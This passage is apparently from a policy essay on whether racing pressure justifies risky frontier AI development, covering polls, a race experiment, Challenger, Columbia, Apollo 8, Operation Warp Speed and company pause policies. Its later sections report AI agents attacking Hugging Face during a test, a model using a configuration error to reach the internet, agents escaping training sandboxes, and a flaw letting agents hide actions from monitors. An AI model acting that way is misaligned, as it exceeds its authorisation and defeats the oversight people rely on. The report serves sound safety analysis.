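The answers depend on the wording. More than three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to slow down or stop, but 48% of Politico's chose a pause when the alternative was to continue. Fear of catastrophe doesn't always make people want a pause, since 63% in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation, yet 69% called it important to keep competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people preferred slowing down to stopping, but that most wanted the United States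 to develop AI faster than China.

None of these questions mentions a probability, so a developer can't learn from the answers whether the public would accept a 2% chance of extinction, or one in a million, in return for particular benefits. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) comes closest. It found that 35% of 1,000 Americans agreed that "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks", while 37% disagreed. Respondents could have been thinking of anything from homework to human extinction. A better survey would state the chance of catastrophe, the benefit and the length of the delay, and vary each to see where people changed their minds.

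Even a perfect survey of Americans would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. It also wouldn't be consent, because answering a poll doesn't authorise anything. Respondents do agree on some conditions. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The same share of Quinnipiac's respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A company that goes ahead without either can't claim the American public's support.

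Häggström wants voters to decide this at elections, and Americans voted for a new Congress on 3 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of those polled thought AI was moving too fast, and that data centres had become an issue in major races. But few thought either party was better at handling AI, so a voter who wanted to refuse the gamble had no obvious party to vote for.

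## Checking whether pressure has distorted the judgement

An argument from urgency can be valid and still rest on bad estimates, because the people making them are often in a hurry and have a lot to gain from one answer. Pressure can lead people to overestimate the chance of success, exaggerate how bad the default outcome would be, or accept a gamble they would normally refuse.

Pressure can reverse a decision without changing any estimate, by shifting the burden of proof. Suppose a developer needs a 60% chance of success to justify going ahead, and its experts can say only that the chance is between 40% and 80%. Neither supporters nor critics can prove their case, so the project waits if supporters have to prove that the chance is high enough and goes ahead if critics have to prove that it is too low.

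None of this refutes an argument, since a person under pressure may still be right. But it is a good reason to ask people who are not under the same pressure to redo the estimate.

### An experiment with an AI race

Formal models of an AI race assume that the players calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play an idealised race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, after excluding those who ran out of time, failed a comprehension test or couldn't finish.

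Each participant ran a company in a race against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they tied.

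Only a winner could suffer a setback for unsafe choices, and a setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk of a setback, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The maximum was 10% for one group of participants, 60% for another and 90% for a third.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%. Participants chose it 56% of the time in both groups, and the groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They measured this attitude by asking everyone to pick one of six gambles, from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but the answers did not predict how people behaved in the race.

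The group with a 10% maximum risk chose unsafe development more often (64% of the time), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han report that the odds of a participant choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the competitor had chosen it in the previous round. They also report that people took more risks when they were behind. They conclude that unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, not on the level of risk or on personal attitudes to it.

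The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Being ahead was associated with safer choices only when both players had just played safe, and this association was barely statistically significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of position and of the competitor's last move both narrowly missed significance. They describe these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

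The participants also may not have misjudged anything. The table shows what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race if both players made the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe competitor | Safe against an unsafe competitor | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

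If these were the only options, a player with a 60% or 90% maximum risk would do best to copy the competitor, so reacting to the competitor was often sensible. But players could also mix their choices, and against a competitor that always played safe, a single unsafe choice won the whole prize. Even with a 90% maximum, one unsafe choice in nine rounds carried only a 10% risk, and it raised average earnings from 59 to 99.

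More troublingly, people were no more careful when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, even though two players who were always unsafe would earn a quarter as much at the higher risk. An AI company's board should not assume that its managers will slow down just because the estimated danger has risen.

### Time pressure and being behind

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how time pressure affects risk-taking. In *Tempus fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found that time pressure made no difference when people could only gain from a gamble, but made them more cautious when they could only lose. When they could either gain or lose, it made them more averse to losses and more eager for gains, depending on how the researchers described the choice.

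In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (2017), Michael Kirchler and colleagues studied more than 1,700 people in three countries. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait at least seven or 20 seconds. The hurried group took more risks to avoid a loss and was more cautious about gains, though the result for gains was less robust.

The two studies conflict over losses, which matter most here because people who argue from urgency usually describe the default outcome as a loss, such as defeat by China or deaths from disease. A rushed decision-maker will be too willing to gamble to avoid that loss if Kirchler and colleagues are right, and too cautious if Kocher and colleagues are right.

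Kirchler and colleagues also found that people chose more erratically when they were rushed than when they had to wait. Random errors are dangerous if any one of several developers can act alone. Suppose four companies will each go ahead only if they estimate at least a 60% chance of success. The true chance is 50%, and each company's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chance that at least one company wrongly goes ahead is about 9%. If pressure doubles the size of the errors, that chance rises to about 50%, even though the companies are no more optimistic on average. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

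The evidence on people who are behind is mixed too. In weightlifting, competitors announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can measure how much risk they take separately from how well they perform. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) found that the lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those much further back took fewer. If companies behave the same way, the developer taking the greatest risks will be one close behind the leaders rather than the one in last place.

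Fund managers compete for a place in the annual rankings. Using monthly returns, Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported in 1996 that funds that had done badly by mid-year took more risk in the second half. The effect disappeared when Jeffrey Busse repeated the analysis with daily returns in 2001.

Nobody knows how far results from small bets apply to frontier developers. Participants in the AI-race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became more cautious as real payoffs rose to as much as 90 times their original size, so executives may be more careful than these players. But a company that builds superintelligence passes most of the risk on to others, which makes the risk easier to accept than it was for the players, who bore all the risk of their unsafe choices.

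Hurrying for seven seconds is also different from working towards a launch for two years. As *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* explains, researchers isolate the effect of time pressure by assigning people to it at random. Employees of frontier developers chose to work there, and they may cope with pressure better than most people or enjoy risk more. Studies of large engineering programmes can't separate the effects of pressure and self-selection as well as experiments can, but they show what experienced people did when lives were at stake.

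### Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings and let hot gas escape. At the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C).

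The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony about the telephone conference that followed. George Hardy of NASA said that he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He is widely quoted as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He said the words were out of context but accepted that he might have used some of them.

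Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

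Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the change until days afterwards. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Brian Russell, another Thiokol manager, called this an impossible standard. He said that to prove a launch is unsafe, you have to show that it will fail, but the engineers were only saying that the risk had gone up significantly.

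Mulloy's side had a reasonable objection, since hot gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F. But the discussion focused on flights with damaged rings. When investigators added the undamaged flights, they found damage on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The engineers could have made a much stronger case with data they already had, so pressure was not the only cause of the mistake.

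The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, and managers about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and lose only one. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

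Mason told investigators that the remarks by Hardy and Mulloy had made little difference to him, but Boisjoly thought management was under a lot of pressure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. They had come to accept damaged rings as normal over many flights, following procedure at each step. If she is right, asking managers whether they feel reckless will reveal very little.

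### Columbia

The shuttle programme's next disaster involved a launch date more than a year away. NASA planned to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, because it needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep the station on budget and on time. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the date was realistic at first, but then technical problems grounded the shuttles and used up the spare time in the schedule.

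NASA kept its target launch date. Its headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it, and technicians worked through holidays to save days. In December 2002, the programme's own chart showed the most probable launch date as between 19 March and 19 April, with the target still at 19 February.

In October 2002, a large piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. NASA had opened a formal investigation after every earlier foam loss it had noticed from that part of the tank. Such an investigation normally had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next flight. This time managers only asked for a study. They first set its due date after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight as well.

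NASA's safety office also calculated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same place again. The calculation left out three earlier losses, and the board later found two more that nobody had noticed. Foam had actually come off there on about one flight in ten. NASA had planned ten flights in less than 16 months to meet its deadline. The chance of losing foam from that place at least once in those flights was about 65%, compared with about 10% under the safety office's estimate.

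Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Managers declined to request pictures of the wing from orbit. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, wrote in an email that the earlier justification for flying with foam loss had been "lousy", but she was mainly worried about the next flight. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

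Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they had not put undue pressure on anyone to meet the date. Employees disagreed, and the board thought the evidence supported them, but it concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. One employee thought the pressure probably affected decisions subconsciously, even though nobody wanted it to.

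### Apollo 8

In August 1968, NASA was planning to test its lunar module in Earth orbit, but the module was late. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the next Apollo crew around the Moon without one. The CIA had warned that the Soviet Union might try to fly people around the Moon by the end of the year. In September, the Soviet spacecraft Zond 5 carried two tortoises around the Moon and brought them back alive.

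The plan looked reckless because nobody had left Earth orbit before and the Saturn V, the rocket the mission would use, had never carried a crew. On the rocket's previous flight, in April, two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart. Less than two years earlier, a fire during a rehearsal for the first Apollo flight had killed three astronauts.

NASA's official history, *Chariots for Apollo* (1979), describes how the agency kept the decision open. Engineers diagnosed the rocket's faults and tested repairs on the ground. Another crew would test the spacecraft in Earth orbit on Apollo 7, and NASA would commit to the Moon only if that flight went well. It did, and on 12 November the agency announced that Apollo 8 would go to the Moon. If something had gone wrong after launch, Apollo 8 could still have stayed in Earth orbit, or swung around the Moon and come home without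 entering lunar orbit.

Three days before the launch, NASA's head of safety for crewed flights, Jerome Lederer, warned in a speech that the mission carried great risks, some of them unforeseen. He said the vehicle had 5.6 million parts, so even 99.9% reliability would mean 5,600 defects. The better-known odds were private at the time and come from later accounts. Chris Kraft, the director of flight operations, is said to have told the commander's wife, Susan Borman, that her husband had a fifty-fifty chance of coming home. William Anders, one of the crew, recalled thinking they had about a one-in-three chance of not returning.

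Apollo 8 circled the Moon ten times and landed safely on 27 December. If the chance of a safe return was one in two, or even two in three, the crew's survival is weak evidence that the decision was right. In April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and its crew survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so the same failure would have killed its crew.

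The decision is easier to defend because the crew volunteered. Frank Borman, James Lovell and Anders were experienced pilots who knew the dangers and could have refused. Borman had also served on the board that investigated the fire. An AI executive who cites Apollo 8 as an example of justified boldness should address this difference, because a failed AI project could also harm people who never agreed to the risk.

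### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, with COVID-19 killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop vaccines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in February 2021 that companies had saved time by overlapping stages of testing normally completed one after another, and by starting mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

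If a vaccine failed, its doses would be worthless. The government accepted much of that financial risk by supporting six candidates and committing billions of dollars. It agreed to pay AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion, for example, but American regulators never authorised the company's vaccine. Early production couldn't harm patients, because nobody outside the trials would receive a dose until regulators had seen the results.

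The large trials went ahead. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000, and in each trial half received a placebo. When a volunteer in Britain developed a serious neurological illness in September, AstraZeneca stopped its trials worldwide, and the American trial stayed paused for almost seven weeks.

President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready by the election on 3 November. In October, despite resistance from the White House, the Food and Drug Administration published guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. Pfizer announced its first results six days after the election. The agency authorised the first two vaccines in December, after trials found them about 95% effective at preventing symptomatic COVID-19.

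A critic can say that even this was too slow. Moderna had designed its vaccine in January 2020, and by December about 3,000 Americans were dying each day. Some researchers had proposed deliberately infecting young volunteers to get results sooner. That would have sped up the work without giving the public an untested vaccine, because the added risk would have fallen on people who had agreed to it, as it did on Apollo 8.

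Operation Warp Speed is the most useful of the four cases for someone who accepts that the emergency is real. The government spent money to save time and kept the tests that protected patients. An AI developer could do something similar by paying for computers to stand idle while it finishes testing a model. But unlike a vaccine in a warehouse, a superintelligence may be dangerous while it is still being tested.

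### When pressure makes people too cautious

Pressure can also cause harm by making people too cautious. Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz reported in 1981 that people chose less risky gambles when they had little time, and paid more attention to what they might lose. Kocher and colleagues also found that people took fewer risks under time pressure when gambling over losses.

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the Japanese authorities hurriedly evacuated the surrounding area. About 50 frail patients from one hospital and its nearby care home died during the evacuation or soon after. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have since counted more than 2,000 deaths from the stress and disruption of the disaster, while Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation. The authorities could not know how bad the accident would become, and it may have been reasonable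 to move healthy people quickly. But moving the sick without proper medical care killed people who would have been safer staying a few more days.

A regulator could make a similar mistake after a frightening AI incident, for instance by banning an unrelated medical system. Officials also know that the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a cure they delayed. Anyone who checks a developer for signs of pressure should therefore apply the same checks to those who want to stop the developer. They too may have decided before seeing the evidence, or may demand proof that nobody could provide.

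### Warning signs and their limits

People under pressure are poor judges of whether it has distorted their judgement, so it is better to look for signs that an outsider can check. The two shuttle disasters suggest several such signs.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The date never moves, whatever the evidence | Columbia: NASA kept its target after its own forecast had slipped by one to two months | What finding would make us postpone? |
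| Safety results will arrive after the decision | Columbia: managers postponed the foam study until after the flight | Which results are we deciding without? |
| Critics have to prove that the step is dangerous | Challenger: Thiokol had to show that the rings would fail | What must supporters show before we go ahead? |
| Managers give much better odds than engineers | Challenger: 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 100 | Has anyone asked the engineers separately? |
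| Exceptions become routine | Challenger: Mulloy had waived a restriction on the boosters before six flights in a row | How often have we waived this rule? |
| Bad news doesn't reach the people who decide | Challenger: the officials in charge of the launch never heard about the engineers' objections | Who disagreed, and who knows about it? |

Another sign of distortion is that the reason for hurrying changes while the plan stays the same. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone. Apollo 8 also had a deadline and a rival, but NASA would have changed its plan if Apollo 7 had failed. The vaccine trials were urgent too, but they stopped when a volunteer fell ill. So the best evidence that pressure has not distorted the judgement is a bad result that delayed the work.

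These signs come from a few famous cases, and investigators looked for them after they knew the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who knew how an event had ended thought that ending had been more likely than the others did, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Many shuttle flights with tight schedules and damaged parts landed safely, and nobody held a public inquiry into them. The Columbia board wrote that an aggressive schedule is often a sign of a healthy organisation.

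Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of projects end in disaster, and that a certain warning sign appears in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. A project with the sign then has about a 4% chance of disaster. The sign doubles the estimated risk, but about 96% of the projects that show it still avoid disaster. That would justify a few weeks of independent review for an ordinary project, but not cancellation. A rise from 2% to 4% matters far more for a project that could kill everyone.

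Some of these signs are already visible in AI. OpenAI released Astra even though its testers could not tell whether it was safe. Their uncertainty did not count as a reason to wait, much as Thiokol's had not. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training runs for safety reasons, so their schedules can change. OpenAI's board could write down now which test results would make it postpone its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, and later check whether the company kept to that list.

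## Setting conditions for going ahead and checking whether they hold

Most of the numbers in an argument from urgency are guesses, so a board or regulator can rarely calculate whether to go ahead. But it can insist on seven conditions that would make going ahead easier to defend, though a company that met them all could still be wrong to build superintelligence.

### Seven conditions

The developer should publish its estimates of the chance of catastrophe if it takes the next step and if it doesn't. Outsiders can't challenge an estimate they haven't seen, or notice when it changes. In 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI would go really badly at 25%. In November 2026, he wrote that developers could make the risks "very small" with the right choices, a line quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The statements are compatible, but nobody can work out from them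 how likely he thinks Anthropic's next model is to cause a catastrophe.

The project should also have a stopping rule, a condition set in advance that requires it to halt. The condition has to be measurable, or people who want to continue will decide that it hasn't been met yet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small-scale example. Automated monitors watch the company's most capable models while they train with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Doubt is therefore reason enough to stop, as it should have been at Thiokol. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the activity it monitors. This rule pauses only one activity, but a rule for halting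 a whole project would need a similar trigger.

An outside checker has to confirm that the company follows its rule, because the company has a strong incentive to interpret the rule in its own favor. The checker needs access to unreleased models and internal records, and the right to publish its findings without the company's permission.

A developer should take reversible steps before irreversible ones, so that it can still act on what it learns. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and tried smaller ones first. But even work inside a company can have effects that can't be reversed. OpenAI's agents began an attack on Hugging Face during an internal test, and deleting the model would not undo the attack.

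A developer that claims to need its lead for safety should use the lead for safety. Outsiders can ask about staffing, which is a rough sign of whether it does. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

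The company should keep open an offer to stop if its rivals stop too. In an assurance game, the rivals would have reason to accept, and the company gives up little until they do. If a company won't make this offer, its claim that it continues only because of the race is weak.

The last condition is a review date, when someone with the power to halt the work checks whether the original reason for hurrying still applies. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. It needed such a review in November 1944, when captured documents indicated that Germany was not close to having one.

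### How to spend a three-month lead

In an invented example, a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and puts the risk of catastrophe from its own system at 10%. The rival's system would carry a risk of 15%. Each month of safety work cuts the developer's risk by 5% of its current level, so after three months the risk is 10% × 0.95³, or about 8.6%.

Waiting may also let the rival finish first, because the three-month lead is only an estimate. If r is the chance of that, the total risk after waiting, in percent, is

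8.6(1 − r) + 15r

If r is 20%, the total is 9.9%, so waiting is slightly better than launching now, which has a total of 10%. If r is 30%, the total is 10.5%, and waiting is worse. The two choices are equal when r is about 22%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Own risk after three months | Waiting wins if the rival's chance of being first is below |
|---|---|---|
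| None | 8.6% | 22% |
| Safety work cuts the risk by 10% a month | 7.3% | 35% |
| Safety work cuts the risk by 2% a month | 9.4% | 11% |
| The rival's system carries a 30% risk | 8.6% | 7% |
| The rival's system carries an 11% risk | 8.6% | 59% |

The developer's estimate of its rival's risk affects the answer more than anything else in the table. A developer that wants to launch can justify it by doubling that estimate, which is a good reason to make it publish the estimates for both its rival and itself. If the developer spends the three months on something other than safety, its own risk stays at 10%, and a 20% chance of losing the lead raises the total risk to 11%.

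The developer could wait one or two months instead of three or none. Suppose the rival's chance of being first is 2% after one month, 8% after two and 30% after three. The total risk is then 9.6% if the developer waits one month, 9.5% if it waits two and 10.5% if it waits three, so it should wait two. It could review the rival's progress at the end of each month and shorten or extend the wait.

These estimates are guesses, so the difference between 9.9% and 10% is too small to favour either choice. When two choices are this close, it is normally better to wait, because waiting keeps options open. Here, though, a rival might launch during the wait, and that would be just as irreversible as the developer's own launch.

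### Irving's conditional pause

Waiting looks better if it might persuade the rival to wait as well. Under the conditional pause that Geoffrey Irving defends against Alexander, a company stops first and resumes if the others don't follow. This is less demanding than a unilateral pause, in which the company stays stopped whatever the others do. But the company still has to give up part of its lead before it knows whether anyone else will stop too.

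In the example, if both companies stopped for a year of safety work, the leader's risk would fall to 5.4%. If a failed offer wastes a month and gives the rival a 5% chance of being first, it raises the total risk from 10% to 10.25%. The offer is then worth making if the rival is more than about 5% likely to accept. A leader that stopped permanently would leave the world with the rival's 15% risk if the rival didn't follow, so stopping would be worthwhile only if the rival was more than about 52% likely to follow. Much of the argument against stopping alone therefore doesn't apply to Irving's version.

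Irving also argues that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. If he is right, a company that hears only that a competitor's next model is running late will probably carry on as before. A pause meant to persuade other companies to join has to be obvious from outside, with a public start, a date for resuming, and a statement of what the others would have to do. The same inertia might help once several companies have paused, because none would be likely to restart on a rumour.

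Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to do something similar. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The example supports him, since a risk that falls by 5% a month takes 45 months to go from 10% to 1%. But Bostrom's case for pausing late counts against him, because a country that uses up its lead on an early pause can't use it for a later one.

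Companies could also agree beforehand on what would make them pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses some of its work and the others are told, so that they can pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the danger and put precautions in place. A failed test is much clearer evidence than a rumour about a rival's schedule.

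Such an agreement may be illegal, however, because competitors that jointly hold back products can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. A conditional pause is probably safer legally because the first company acts alone, though its public invitation to rivals might still raise concerns under competition law.

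If frontier laboratories won't make a conditional pledge to stop work, their employees could. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying these employees to find out whether they would publicly sign any version of such a pledge. Each of them would at least learn how many colleagues were waiting for someone else to go first.

### Safety policies with exits

Anthropic once had a stopping rule for its whole project. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to meet its own safety requirements. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A later version added a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer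 reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. It no longer has to stop for lack of safeguards if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said that tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a list of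 safety goals.

The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, and it is the participation test again. But Anthropic already knew about such rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A stopping rule is useful because it binds a company when it has a lot to lose by stopping, so the rule fails if the company can rewrite it as that moment approaches. Mowshowitz's *AI #160* (2026) describes the new version as going back on previous promises. Anthropic could have replaced the pledge with a conditional pause, which would have answered its objection about rivals.

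OpenAI's clause on competitors sets conditions for relaxing a safeguard because a rival has released a high-risk system without one. The company says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the decision, and check that relaxing the safeguard wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

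If every company had OpenAI's clause, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, but no further. Google DeepMind's wording sets no such limit. Either clause depends on what a company believes about its rivals, which it will usually have to judge from incomplete evidence. Irving's observation is mildly reassuring, because companies that ignore ambiguous evidence won't relax their safeguards in response to it either.

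The Business Times made the more sweeping claim, in a photo caption, that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure. It named neither the nine companies nor a source. Anthropic's change is well documented, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have left themselves room to make one, but that doesn't show that nine companies did. The figure is too poorly supported to repeat without a list of the companies.

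### What the companies did between July and September 2026

The companies' written promises had therefore become easier to escape, but in the summer of 2026 the companies behaved better than their policies required. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for the latest models it planned to release.

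According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two weeks later another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

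These were real sacrifices, and a company that cared only about its schedule wouldn't have made them. But OpenAI made each decision itself, none depended on a rival stopping, and most came after a model had already escaped.

Public statements from the period committed their signatories to less. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from 1,386 employees of frontier companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which describes the problem a conditional pause is supposed to solve.

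Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a three-stage plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, American developers would adopt common standards, and governments would then negotiate international agreements, perhaps including a limit on how fast AI improves itself. A company could carry out only the first stage alone, and Anthropic promised to do so. Business Standard reports that Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the danger. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

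On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic kept its September promise within five weeks by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer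 data and details of a model's design, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it is checking, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges the ties, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some laboratory employees. A financial auditor with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw.

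The October terms prevent Anthropic from suppressing an outside report it dislikes, but they don't give METR the power to halt a training run. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in large banks, but those supervisors have government authority.

METR's earlier work suggests that it can still be useful. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report afterwards. In October METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, including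 one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

### What happened from October to December

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes how OpenAI used the pause to move its models into offline environments and set teams of AI agents to break out of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems before resuming, and that its monitors would have caught any easy route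 to the internet. Finding such serious flaws in 11 days is a good argument for pausing, but it also raises worries about how secure training was in the months before.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve alignment and protection against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of the lead given up. In the worked example, six weeks would use up half the developer's lead but reduce its own risk only from 10% to 9.3%.

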